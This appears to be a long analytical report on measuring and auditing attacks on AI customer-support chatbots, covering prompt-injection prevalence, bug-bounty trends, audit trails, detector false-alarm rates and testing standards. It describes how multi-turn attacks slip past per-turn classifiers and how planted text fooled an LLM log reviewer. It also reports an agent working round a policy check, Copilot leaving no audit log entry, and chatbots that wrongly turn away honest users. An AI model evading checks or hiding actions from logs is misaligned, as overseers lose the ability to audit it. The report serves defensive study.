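Researchers can also search public web pages for text meant to manipulate any AI system that reads them. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari et al. (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl's October 2025 archive for 3,963 suspicious phrases, then reviewed the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles. They confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, about eight of every million pages searched. Two other sources raised the total to 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages.

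Most of the instructions were not attacks in the usual sense. Site owners had written about four-fifths of those in Common Crawl, often to keep AI programs from copying their content or to make them produce nonsense. Only 13 of the 15,387 instructions tried to extract secrets, and another 157 tried to make the AI run a harmful command. Both kinds mainly targeted customer-support agents. Only 220 instructions in Common Crawl came from users' comments and posts, which is where an outsider would place one to reach a shop's chatbot through a review. The true numbers are higher, because a search for known phrases will miss attacks with unusual wording, but the numbers found are tiny shares of 1.2 billion addresses.

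Khodayari and colleagues then tested how often 13 models followed such instructions while summarizing a page. The highest rate was 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the models also received the page's structure, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. The chatbot plugins mostly strip out the structure and keep the visible text, which is the riskier format. However, stripping out the structure also removes many instructions hidden in the page's code.

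Google repeated a similar search on several versions of the archive, which excludes most social media. It reported in April 2026 that malicious instructions had increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. This is one of the few trends measured with the same method at different times. At that pace, the number would triple in a year. But Google gave no absolute figures, so the increase could be from 100 to 132, which a few pranksters could explain, or from 10,000 to 13,200. Google also found little sophistication and no significant use of the advanced attacks that researchers had already published.

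Forcepoint, a security company, ran its own search and reached similar conclusions. Neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Forcepoint thought that identical wording on several sites suggested organized tools. That is possible, but site owners who dislike AI scrapers evidently copy wording from each other too. In the larger academic sample, 54 templates accounted for 95% of all instructions, including many defensive ones.

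Traffic to AI systems would be better evidence than web pages, because a planted instruction may sit on a page that no chatbot ever reads. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) says that detections of long malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed. This figure is unusually useful because it is a share of prompts and not just a count. However, Check Point sells the detector, and the figure covers only the traffic the company can see. A few new customers or a more sensitive detector could produce the same rise. False alarms also matter a great deal at such low rates. If the detector wrongly flagged one harmless prompt in 200, those errors would account for half of that 1%.

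### Flaws that paid testers report

HackerOne runs programs in which companies pay outside researchers for reporting security flaws. HackerOne (2025) announced that valid reports of prompt injection had risen by 540% in a year. The number of customer programs that included AI rose by 270% over the same period, to 1,121, so the increase in reports may partly reflect the larger number of programs rather than a growing problem.

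A rise of 540% means 6.4 times as many reports, and a rise of 270% means 3.7 times as many programs. Reports per program therefore rose by about 73% (6.4 ÷ 3.7 ≈ 1.73), which is substantial but much less alarming than 540%. HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report*, which covers July 2024 to June 2025, puts the rise in reports of AI flaws of all kinds at 210%, so the number of those reports per program fell by about 16%. Both calculations are rough because HackerOne also counted a program as including AI if someone had found a valid AI flaw in it, so finding more flaws could itself raise the number of programs.

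The next edition suggests that growth then almost stopped. In HackerOne (2026), which has data up to June 2026, valid AI reports rose 222% over two years. If both editions started from the same baseline, reports were at 3.1 times their original level after one year and 3.22 times after two, so they grew by only about 4% in the second year. HackerOne may have changed how it classifies reports, which would make this comparison invalid. Reports about chatbots revealing their operator's instructions rose 557% in two years, much faster than the total.

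Better tools for finding flaws could also raise the count without any change in the chatbots. In McKinsey's *HackerOne CEO Kara Sprague on how AI is reshaping cybersecurity*, Sprague says that total vulnerability reports had risen by 76% in a year and that the valid share had held steady. But HackerOne's annual totals of valid reports rose by only about 9%, from 84,900 to 92,194. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they cover different periods.

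Above all, these figures count flaws found by people whom companies invited to look, not attacks by criminals. Each reported flaw adds one to the total, whether a thousand criminals are exploiting it or none has noticed it. HackerOne also sells security testing for AI systems, so it benefits when the figures worry potential customers.

Public records of software flaws have the same limitation, but they show what kinds of flaws people find. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) examined 295 security advisories for software that uses language models, posted on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The flaws were mostly conventional, and the most common type let an outsider's input run as program code. This fits the earlier case reports, where the fault usually lay in ordinary software around the chatbot.

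### What 1,000 reported attempts could mean

These counts cannot be added together to show a wave of attacks, because they cover different things (requests, sessions, pages, prompts and flaws), and a flaw can exist without an attack. Calculating an attack rate requires the number of attempts and the total number of conversations for the same chatbots over the same period.

No large platform seems to have published both the number of attempted attacks on its chatbot and the total number of conversations. Klarna announced that its assistant held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, but did not say how many were attempts at fraud. Meta gave an upper bound on the number of Instagram victims, but not the number of failed attempts or honest recovery requests.

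Suppose that a platform detected 500 attempts last year and 1,000 this year. Last year, its chatbots held 10 million conversations, 1,000 of which were attempts, and the platform detected half of them. At least three different changes could explain this year's figure:

| Explanation | Conversations | Actual attempts | Share detected | Reported attempts | Attempts per million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
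| Last year | 10 million | 1,000 | 50% | 500 | 100 |
| Rising threat | 10 million | 2,000 | 50% | 1,000 | 200 |
| Better detection | 10 million | 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 100 |
| More chatbots | 20 million | 2,000 | 50% | 1,000 | 100 |

Reported attacks double in all three cases. In the first, attackers have become more active. In the second, only the platform's knowledge has changed, and its customers may even be safer. In the third, a given conversation is no more likely to be an attack, but twice as many people lose their accounts if the success rate stays the same. A platform deciding how well to protect each chatbot should care most about the rate of attacks per conversation, while a regulator concerned about victims should also look at the total number of attacks.

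Real changes will usually have all three causes. HackerOne's figures probably do, since companies opened more AI systems to testing while researchers got better tools and became more interested in AI. A platform could separate the causes fairly easily by publishing its number of conversations alongside its detected attempts, and by regularly planting known test attacks to measure what share its detector catches.

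### Are attacks increasing?

The data support the experts' prediction of more attacks, but less firmly than the many alarming statistics suggest. The growth in exposure is the best-supported part. The number of websites with the studied plugins rose by more than half in eight months, and the plugins were gaining tools. If attempts per chatbot stayed constant, total attempts would rise with the number of chatbots, so the prediction could come true even if criminals were no more interested in chatbots than before.

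There is moderate evidence that interest in attacking AI systems has also grown. Google's count of malicious web pages, Check Point's detections and HackerOne's prompt injection reports per program all rose. All three companies sell security products or services, but their agreement is still some evidence because they measured different things in different ways. However, HackerOne's overall AI reports fell relative to the number of programs and then seem to have leveled off. The academic web search also found very few attempts to steal anything.

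The evidence is weakest for account takeover through support chatbots, the danger the experts had in mind when they commented on Instagram. None of these sources counted such attempts, and nobody has yet measured whether the average support chatbot faces more of them than it did a year ago. A rise is still more likely than not, because more platforms are giving chatbots access to accounts and the Instagram hackers showed that such attacks can be worth the effort. That forecast rests on the incentives and on one well-documented campaign.

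## What conversation records can and cannot show an auditor

To find out how often people attack its support chatbot, an operator has to look in its own records. An auditor, meaning anyone inside or outside the company who checks afterwards whether the chatbot followed the platform's rules, has to use the same records. Reading the chats works badly for detecting account takeover, because nearly all chats are harmless and a thief can type the same words as an honest owner.

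### Counting the paths

Suppose a web form for account recovery has three yes-or-no questions. An auditor can try all eight paths in an afternoon and record what proof of ownership each one requires. Her findings hold for every future user, as long as nobody changes the form.

Suppose a chatbot user can make ten different moves at each turn, such as giving a new address, claiming to have lost a phone, repeating the request or asking for a human. An eight-turn chat then has 100 million possible paths, and trying one per second would take more than three years. The true number is far larger, because people can word each move in many ways and the model may answer the same words differently on different days.

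However, most of these paths lead to the same few tool calls, and an auditor can test a fixed check on those calls without knowing what conversation led to them. The number of paths is a good reason not to audit a chatbot by listing its conversations, but it doesn't rule out other kinds of audit.

The auditor can't list the paths in advance, so she has to work from what happened. She may want to reconstruct one suspicious case or search all cases for broken rules, and both depend on what the operator recorded.

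### What a useful record holds

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) defines an audit trail as a chronological, tamper-evident record that links technical events to the people responsible for them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) wants developers of AI agents to log inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs and outcomes. For a request like Ruth's, a useful record would hold roughly the following:

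| Part of the record | What it reveals | What is hard to establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Messages, with times | What the person claimed, and in what order | Whether the person kept trying after a refusal |
| Model version and settings | Which model answered | Whether an update caused or cured the fault |
| Operator's instructions and any documents the model read | Which rules the model had | Whether the model broke a rule or never had one |
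| Tool calls, with their details and results | Which account changed, and to which address | Whether the chatbot acted or only said it had |
| Identity checks, with account, result and time | What proof came before the change | Whether the platform had any reason to believe the person |
| Addresses on file before the chat, and notices sent | Whether a link went to a known mailbox and whether the owner got a warning | Who held the account before, since it may now show only the thief's address |

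One missing field can make a rule impossible to check. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three verdicts on an action: it complied with the rule, it broke the rule, or the record cannot settle the matter. They prove that the third is unavoidable if the rule depends on a field missing from every relevant entry, however many events the operator logs. For example, if a log records where each reset link was sent but not the addresses on file at the time, an auditor cannot tell whether a link went to a stranger.

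Such gaps seem to be common. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study that ran existing agent logs through an automated rule checker. The logs rarely contained approvals and never contained timestamps, so the checker could not determine whether an approval came before the action it was supposed to permit. It could do little more than flag risky types of action.

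Failed attempts belong in the record too. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, runs into a policy check, rewrites the email and then gets a human's approval. If the log contains only the final email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the rules or found a way around them. Similarly, if a thief fails two identity checks and passes the third, a log of only the third would omit the earlier failures.

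The Singapore document also calls for recording the model's reasoning, including plans it rejected. This can give an investigator useful leads, but it is weak evidence of what happened, because the model's account of what it read or why it acted may be wrong. Shah and Kathrotia therefore recommend that the software around the model write each entry, in a store the model can't change. They also recommend a hash chain, in which every entry contains a short fingerprint computed from the previous entry. If someone alters an old entry, the later fingerprints no longer match. In tests by Nian and colleagues, checking actions before they ran and writing tamper-evident records added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, too little to notice in a chat where replies take seconds.

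### Replaying a failure

Engineers often investigate a fault by reproducing it, but the same conversation with a language model may end differently the second time because models usually pick each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so identical requests should get identical answers.

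In practice, a model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports sending a model one question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at this setting and getting 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and more differences followed.

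The cause was the load on the server. A server handles many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds up numbers. Computers round at each step, so a different order can give a slightly different sum, which occasionally changes which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. A replay can therefore depend on how many other people were using the service at the time. The researchers wrote software that avoids the problem, and all 1,000 answers then matched, but their software took 42 seconds to finish a speed test that the standard software finished in 26.

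*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) points out that even this repair works only on one fixed combination of hardware and software. A platform that rents its model from another company may not control either. It may also have changed the chatbot's instructions or tools since the incident, and the account will be different if a thief has taken it over.

An agent's actions are more repeatable than its words. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six models 19 office tasks ten times each. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between runs averaged 0.87 for the sequence of tools and 0.69 for the details passed to them, while fewer than 5% of the final replies matched exactly. Differences in the details did not predict failure in these tasks, since many were trivial, such as a capital letter in a name. In account recovery, though, the details include which account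 to change and which address to attach. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found more variation in its 8,000 runs, where identical inputs led to an average of 2.3 different sequences of actions for the most consistent model and 4.2 for the least.

One replay is weak evidence. If a model makes a forbidden change in 2% of runs, a single replay has a 98% chance of not showing it, and an investigator would need 149 independent replays for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

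*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a program that looks for the step that determined an agent's action. It reruns the case many times from each step and finds the last point at which a fresh decision still changes the outcome. In Shah's example, a support agent reads a message with a planted instruction, looks up the order, decides to pay a refund, issues it and writes a polite confirmation. Blaming the step that issued the refund would be a mistake, because the agent had already decided to pay it. The program found the right step in artificial cases where Shah knew the answer, but it doesn't yet handle tools with real side effects. Even if it did, an investigator would need to run it on a copy of the account system, since a replay on the live one could email the thief another reset link.

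Asking a language model to read the log and name the faulty step takes fewer resources but is much less reliable. On one benchmark of failures in multi-agent systems, the best of the first methods tested picked the right step only about 14% of the time.

Ordinary code is far easier to replay than a chatbot. Given the same request and a copy of the old account data, a fixed check should normally give the same result.

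### Reading a sample or searching every reset

Suppose that 1 conversation in 10,000 is abusive and a reviewer reads 1,000 at random. The chance that her sample contains no abuse is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. For a 95% chance of including at least one abusive conversation, she would have to read about 30,000, which would take 1,500 hours at three minutes each. She would also have to recognize the abusive conversation when she read it.

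Even if an auditor finds no abuse in a sample of 1,000 chats, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. On a platform with a million chats a month, that would mean up to about 3,000 abusive chats.

Reading a random sample of chats works much better for finding common problems than rare ones. If the chatbot wrongly turns away 5% of honest users, a sample of 1,000 of their chats should contain about 50 such cases, enough to learn what goes wrong.

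For the Instagram flaw, searching the reset records would have been better than reading any number of conversations. The search would list every reset link sent to an address that was not on the account before the chat began. According to Meta, there should have been none, so a single result would have revealed a fault. The search can cover every reset, and nobody has to judge whether a customer sounds suspicious.

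The search should use the address that was on the account before the chat began. If the assistant attached the new address first, as the hackers' video suggests, a search that used the account's current address might have found nothing wrong. A search that relied on the same faulty comparison as the recovery tool would also have found nothing, so an auditor should write her own comparison.

The search is less decisive on a platform that lets people like Ruth register a new address, because the results will also include honest owners. The auditor could narrow the results by looking for one new address on several accounts, a username that changed soon afterwards or a complaint from the previous owner. A more basic problem is that a search finds only the kind of failure that somebody thought to look for. This one is obvious now, but to look for it before April 2026, someone at Meta would have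 had to doubt a check that everyone assumed was working.

### What the 44 days at Instagram imply

According to the dates Meta registered in Maine, 44 days passed between the start of the misuse and its discovery. During that time, either no alarm covered resets sent to unknown addresses or nobody acted on it. That is a serious gap in monitoring for a service that gives people access to accounts.

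Despite the delay, Meta must have had enough data to trace misuse back to April, even though it could not fully separate intruders from owners. In its *Notice of security incident* (2026), dated June 12, the company told users that it had determined the dates "following an investigation". The records were probably good enough to trace the misuse once someone looked for it. Meta also said in the notice that it had fixed the bug, as it had promised to do in its letter to the states a week earlier.

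Meta also hasn't explained how it found the flaw. Krebs on Security reported that instructions began spreading on several Telegram channels the day Meta discovered it, so the company may have learned of it from outsiders. A sudden jump in resets that day could also have set off an internal alarm. Engadget reported that screenshots and videos of the takeovers were also circulating on Telegram, so someone watching those channels could have spotted the flaw without reading any support chats.

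Six weeks is how long the earliest known takeover went unnoticed. Most takeovers may have come in the last few days of that period, so the figure does not mean that thousands of intruders went unnoticed for six weeks.

### Letting software read the logs

Software can scan every conversation instead of a sample, but it misclassifies some. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) describes a detector that scores each turn for suspicious phrases and adds weight when they persist. In a test on 10,654 conversations, it caught 534 of 588 attacks (91%) and wrongly flagged 121 of 10,066 harmless chats (1.2%). About four in five of its alarms were correct.

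That last figure depends on how common attacks were in the test, where they made up about 1 in 18 conversations. If only 1 in 10,000 conversations is an attack, a million conversations contain 100 attacks. The detector would catch about 91 of them and raise about 12,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct.

The same calculation for some other detectors gives worse results:

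| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless chats flagged | False alarms per attack caught, if 1 chat in 10,000 is abusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Peak + Accumulation* | 91% | 1.2% | about 130 |
| Fixed rules in *Sentinel Agents* | 46% | 0% | too few chats to estimate |
| Behavioral check in *Sentinel Agents* | 80% | 50% | about 6,200 |
| ShieldGemma, reading whole conversations | 17% | 10% | about 6,100 |
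| ShieldGemma, reading one turn at a time | 23% | 20% | about 8,700 |

The second and third rows come from *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), which used only 50 adversarial and 50 harmless conversations. All 25 false alarms from the behavioral check were chats in which someone had a legitimate reason to repeat a question, as people do when they have lost an account and can't get an answer. The figures for ShieldGemma, an existing safety classifier, come from *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (2026). Judging each turn separately caught a few more attacks but doubled the false alarms, because the longer a harmless chat is, the more likely it is that one sentence will look bad.

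Attackers can also spread an attack over many turns so that no single message looks alarming. Most classifiers judge each turn on its own, according to *Conf-Guard* (2026). *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) trains a detector on whole conversations, including attacks that escalate over 9 to 32 turns. The paper also includes harmless conversations built to resemble attacks. Ordinary chats rarely look like attacks, so a test without these lookalikes underestimates the false alarm rate.

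Detectors that add up risk over a conversation need a threshold, and a threshold that suits one collection of chats may fail on another. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), one threshold flagged all 120 ordinary conversations in a sample. A better detector from the same project flagged 12% or 20% of about 1,000 ordinary chats, depending on the data used to set its threshold, and a third version flagged none. An operator would have to measure the false alarm rate on its own support chats. The detection rate can also drop. *CivicShield* (2026), a proposed defense for government chatbots, caught 72.9% of 716 adversarial scenarios and did worse on public benchmarks than on scenarios its developers had written.

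All of these tests are also easier than the problem at Instagram. They mostly concern jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model into producing forbidden content and often contain unusual language. A thief's polite request to link a new email address contains no such language for a detector to flag. Even among jailbreaks, the detector in *Peak + Accumulation* had trouble with mild cases. Of the 54 attacks it missed, 39 contained only one weak kind of signal, such as gradual probing.

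Software review is much more practical when it is limited to chats that led to an action, such as a change to an account. Suppose 2% of a million chats led to an account change, and all 100 abusive chats are among those 20,000. A detector as accurate as the one in *Peak + Accumulation* would catch 91 of the abusive chats and raise about 240 false alarms, so more than a quarter of its alarms would be correct. A small team could check all 330 or so flagged chats. This assumes the detector works as well on account theft as on jailbreaks, which is doubtful, but the filter helps any detector.

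Shah and Kathrotia warn that an attacker can plant text to manipulate a language model that reviews logs. In the study they cite, one planted line made a simple check of where information came from miss most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Tying each tool result to the call that produced it, instead of trusting the origin stated in the text, fixed this.

### Privacy limits

When people ask a support desk to help them get an account back, the chat may contain a phone number, a date of birth, a photo of a passport or details of a divorce. AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, guidance from Spain's data protection authority, points out that an agent's logs can also hold data about people who never used the agent. These people keep their legal rights over that data, which can include seeing it or having it erased.

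The authority wants operators to keep logs, partly because agents are hard to audit when the same input can lead to different actions. But it recommends recording only what is needed for security and traceability, replacing names with pseudonyms and setting expiry dates. Inside Privacy's summary of the guidance notes that excessive logging can itself amount to intrusive monitoring. Large stores of chats also attract thieves, and such stores have already leaked at 302.ai and Fireworks AI.

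Deleting records on a schedule limits what an investigator can find. If Meta had deleted everything after 30 days, by May 31 it would have lost the records of the first two weeks of misuse. A sensible compromise is to delete the text of chats fairly soon and keep a small record of account changes for longer.

That small record need not contain readable addresses. Shah and Kathrotia suggest storing some identifiers as keyed hashes, which are codes computed from the identifier and a secret key. The same technique would work for email addresses. The same address always produces the same hash, so an auditor could still search for links to unknown mailboxes without being able to read anyone's address. The operator would have to guard the key, because anyone who had it could hash guessed addresses and look for matches.

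In the United States, hiring another company to process support conversations can lead to lawsuits under wiretap law. In August 2025, a federal court let a class action under the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA) proceed against ConverseNow, whose AI assistant had handled a customer's call to Domino's, according to Wilson Sonsini's *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI Customer Service Provider* (2025). That November, another court refused to dismiss a CIPA claim against Invoca, which allegedly recorded support calls and used AI to turn them into reports and searchable transcripts. The court rejected the argument that Invoca was merely an extension of the company the customer had called, Holland & Knight (2026) reports. *AI changes the conversation around California's wiretap law* (Dinzeo, 2026) reports that a judge also allowed wiretapping claims against the transcription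 company Otter.ai in 2026.

None of these rulings found that a company had broken the law, and Holland & Knight says that courts have decided similar cases both ways. The ConverseNow and Invoca cases concern phone calls, so they may not apply to typed chats. Still, a platform that sends full transcripts to an outside reviewer should expect questions about whether its users agreed to that.

### Checking actions instead of conversations

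These difficulties are a good reason to audit what the chatbot did and was allowed to do. Nian and colleagues treat actions, such as tool calls and approvals, as the unit of audit, and Yagubyan argues that tests should examine tool calls because the wording of replies varies so much. Actions are few compared with messages, an auditor can check them against exact rules, and a record of them exposes less of people's private lives.

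An auditor can review permissions before anything has gone wrong, without reading any chats. A list of what each agent at ServiceNow could do would have shown that one agent could create almost any record, including an administrator account, a permission that deserves a second look.

An audit limited to actions would nevertheless miss several things:

- **Leaks in the reply.** A chatbot that tells a stranger the owner's phone number may have made only a routine lookup, and the harm is in the text it wrote.
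- **False stories within the rules.** A $90 refund for a parcel that did arrive looks like any other refund under a $100 cap. Only the chat shows what the customer claimed.
- **Unsuccessful probing.** Someone who tries thirty stories before finding one that works may leave a single tool call. The other 29 attempts could have given the platform an early warning.
- **Honest people whom the chatbot turns away.** If it refuses Ruth, nothing happens to her account and no action appears in the log. An audit of actions alone would favor a chatbot that refuses everyone.

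The last gap matters most because platforms already have a reason to overlook people who give up. An auditor should start with actions and read the chats behind suspicious actions, but should also read a random sample of chats that ended in refusal. Wrongful refusals are probably common enough for the sample to include some.

Action logs can be wrong too. In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security training company Pistachio found that Microsoft's Copilot assistant could summarize a company file without the audit log showing that it had opened it. A user only had to ask Copilot not to link to the file in its answer. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* reports that Korman found this by accident while testing a product, so some logs probably had gaps that nobody intended. Another researcher had reported the problem a year earlier. Microsoft rated it "important"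 and fixed it in August 2025 but did not tell its customers, as heise online's *AI assistant* also reports.

A hash chain would not have helped, because it protects existing entries but can't reveal one that the software never wrote. A platform can catch such gaps by having the account service keep its own log, separate from the chatbot's, and checking that every address change made through the chatbot appears in both logs.

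## Surveys, standards and the state of testing practice

A chatbot's faults appear in logs only after someone has run into them, so operators prefer to find them before launch. Security researchers say there is no established practice for doing so. This could mean that few companies test, that no written guidance exists on how to test, or that even a well-run test proves little.

### How many companies test

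The most encouraging figure comes from the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), which reports that 64% of organizations assess the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% a year earlier. According to AB magazine, the survey had 804 respondents in 92 countries, including executives, academics and public-sector security leaders. The World Economic Forum wrote the report with Accenture, a consulting firm that sells security services.

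The World Economic Forum asked broadly whether the organization had "a process in place to assess the security of AI tools" before deploying them. An insurer that reviews transcription software before staff can install it could truthfully say yes, even if it had never tested its customer chatbot against attacks. Only 40% said they repeated their reviews, while 24% assessed a tool once. A single assessment soon goes out of date for a chatbot whose model and tools keep changing.

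BetaNews' *Just six percent of CISOs have AI protection in place* (2025) reports on a survey of chief information security officers in which 28% of organizations had done a full security assessment specific to AI. Only 10% had a dedicated AI security team, and in most of the others the regular IT or security staff handled the work.

In *State of Digital Quality in AI* (2025), a survey report by Applause, a company that sells software testing, 32.5% of 619 respondents said their organization used adversarial testing or red teaming on its AI products. This was the least common of the six techniques listed, well behind usability testing (51.5%). Chatbots and customer support tools were the most common AI feature that respondents' organizations were building.

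Even 32.5% may be too high. Nearly half of the roughly 1,150 respondents whose organizations were developing AI features seem not to have answered the question about techniques. If none of those people's organizations did adversarial testing, the share would be about 17%.

Applause repeated the survey in February and March 2026, partly among members of its own tester community. Its report, *Testing AI in 2026* (2026), found that 60.8% of teams had people evaluate their AI's answers and 46.5% relied on human sentiment and usability to decide whether a feature was ready to launch. Meta offered similar evidence when it launched its support assistant.

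*The State of Digital Quality in Testing AI 2026* (Applause, 2026) adds that some teams leave red teaming to the original developers, who can miss critical flaws in their own work. For example, developers who believe a check covers every route have no reason to look for one it misses. About 10% of respondents had no dedicated budget for testing AI. Applause profits when companies worry about such gaps, but its figures are not especially alarming for security marketing.

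The share of companies that test therefore ranges from about a sixth to two-thirds, depending on what counts as testing. None of these surveys asked about chatbots that can change a user's account, so the share of such chatbots that were tested for security before launch is unknown.

### What the documents ask for

OWASP, a nonprofit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security, released version 1 of its *AI Testing Guide* on November 26, 2025. OWASP (2025) says the guide "establishes the missing standard" for testing whether AI systems are trustworthy. The guide contains repeatable test cases for a system's application, model, infrastructure and data layers. Practical DevSecOps, a training company, advises running the guide's prompt injection test case before release. OWASP still classes the guide as an incubator project, its label for work at an early stage.

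A tester could use this guide to plan attacks on a support chatbot, but would have to add the platform's account recovery rules, since a general guide doesn't cover what proof of ownership Instagram or Airbnb requires.

OWASP also publishes ranked lists of risks. In September 2026, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) released a new Top 10 for applications built on language models, which it had checked against thousands of real incidents. Excessive agency, which means giving an AI system more power to act than its job requires, ranked third. A separate Top 10 for agents includes tool misuse and the abuse of identity and privileges. Both lists fit a chatbot that resets passwords fairly well. Testers can use such lists to decide where to look, but the lists do not specify how many attacks to try or what result should stop a launch.

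NIST has several projects on AI agents, but none has yet produced a finished test method. In January 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked companies how they measure and improve the security of AI agents, according to MeriTalk. The law firm Pillsbury says one aim of NIST's agent standards initiative is to develop ways of testing agents.

The project closest to a checklist is NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. (A September 2026 presidential order directed American agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence.") An overlay selects controls from NIST's existing security catalog and adapts them to a particular kind of system. As of October 20, 2026, the overlays for single agents and for groups of agents were still proposals. The only outline NIST had circulated was for predictive AI, which estimates things such as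 credit risk.

On November 9, NIST published a draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), which defines terms for attacks on AI systems and defenses against them. Comments are open until December 18. The draft focuses on agents, and NIST (2026) says it should inform later standards and practice guides. An official vocabulary would help, because people applied the term "prompt injection" loosely to the Instagram takeovers. NIST is also running a blog series on how agents should identify themselves and get permission to act. The second part is *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

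NIST's guideline on authentication, SP 800-63B-4, is older in spirit and much more useful for account recovery. It became final in July 2025, and many of its rules have a yes-or-no answer that a tester can check. NIST requires, for example, that:

- a saved recovery code stops working after one use, and the provider limits how often anyone can guess;
- a new recovery address counts only after the user has entered a code sent there;
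- the provider can store at least two notification addresses for each account, and warns all of them (postal addresses are mostly exempt) when someone recovers it;
- the warning explains what to do if the owner did not make the request.

The guideline also lets a provider add its own recovery method, such as a conversation with a support agent, if it bases the method on a documented risk analysis. Most social media accounts would still need one of the recovery codes, so for those accounts a chatbot's judgment of the user's story would not be enough.

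NIST also requires users to authenticate before adding a new login method, either at the highest level the account supports or at the new method's level if that is lower. A chatbot would break this rule if it accepted an emailed code and then added a security key to an account with 2FA.

In December 2025, the European standards organization ETSI published *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) calls it the first global standard to set minimum security requirements across the whole life of an AI system. An earlier version had 13 principles and five phases, from design to end of life, according to UKAuthority. One of the principles is to carry out appropriate testing and evaluation. The word "appropriate" is reasonable in a standard meant for everything from medical imaging to chatbots, but it sets no threshold that an operator's testing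 could fail to meet.

The ETSI standard is voluntary. If a European standard helps companies comply with a particular EU law, its catalog entry usually lists that law. The entry from EVS, Estonia's standards body, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists none.

The EU's Digital Services Act is binding and applies its strictest rules to platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Facebook and Instagram. They must pay for an independent audit at least once a year, and the auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. They must also assess "systemic risks" every year, and again before they launch a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

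These risks include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, such as the protection of personal data. Account takeover could count as harm to fundamental rights, but the law doesn't name it, and a platform could argue that its password reset tool has no critical impact on society. The law is clearer that users must be able to choose a way of contacting the platform that doesn't rely solely on automated tools. That option would have helped the Instagram victims whom Meta's AI repeatedly redirected without resolving their problem.

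A yearly audit is also slow compared with a chatbot. An auditor who tried the recovery tool on one random day each year would have about a 12% chance of testing it during a given 44-day period.

The table shows where each document stood in early December 2026.

| Document | Status | What it covers | Binding? | Pass mark? | Account actions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Testing Guide*, OWASP | Version 1, November 2025 | Test cases for four layers of an AI system | No | No overall threshold | Partly, as unsafe agency |
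| Top 10 lists, OWASP GenAI Security Project | Current; model list renewed September 2026 | Ranked risks | No | No | Partly, as excess powers and misused privileges |
| Agent overlays, NIST | Proposed | Existing security controls, adapted to agents | No | None yet | None yet |
| *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Hamin | Draft, open for comment | Terms for attacks and defenses | No | No | Not specifically |
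| SP 800-63B-4, NIST | Final, July 2025 | Login and account recovery | For US government systems | Yes-or-no requirements | Yes, with no special rules for chatbots |
| EN 304 223, ETSI | Final, December 2025 | AI security from design to end of life | No | Requirements, but no attack rate | Not specifically |
| Digital Services Act audits | In force, yearly | Legal duties of very large platforms | Yes, in the EU | Auditor's opinion, but no attack rate | Not by name |

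None of these documents sets an acceptable attack success rate. An operator could follow the voluntary ones carefully and still launch a chatbot that grants 2% of dishonest requests, and that would not count as a failure under any of them. The one document with precise rules for account recovery applies them to the chatbot as it would to any other way of reaching the account, which is probably the right approach.

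### What a clean test proves

Suppose a platform runs 3,000 test chats in which someone asks for a new email address without any proof of ownership, and the chatbot refuses every time. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 3,000 refusals in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%. A chatbot with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in at least 95% of such tests, so the test puts the rate below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. When there are no failures, dividing three by the number of trials gives this approximate upper limit.

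If a live chatbot receives 100,000 such requests a day, even a failure rate of 0.1% means 100 wrongly changed accounts a day. That is 36,500 a year, more than the 20,225 users whom Meta counted as potentially affected at Instagram. To show with the same confidence that the chatbot fails at most once a day, the platform would need about 300,000 clean trials. Software can run that many, and if each chat cost five cents, the total would be $15,000, which a large platform could easily afford.

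A single failure in 3,000 trials weakens the result more than people expect, raising the upper limit on the failure rate from about 0.10% to 0.16%. If testers then correct the chatbot's instructions, repeating only the failed chat isn't enough to pass the test, because the corrected chatbot is a new version and the 2,999 refusals came from the old one.

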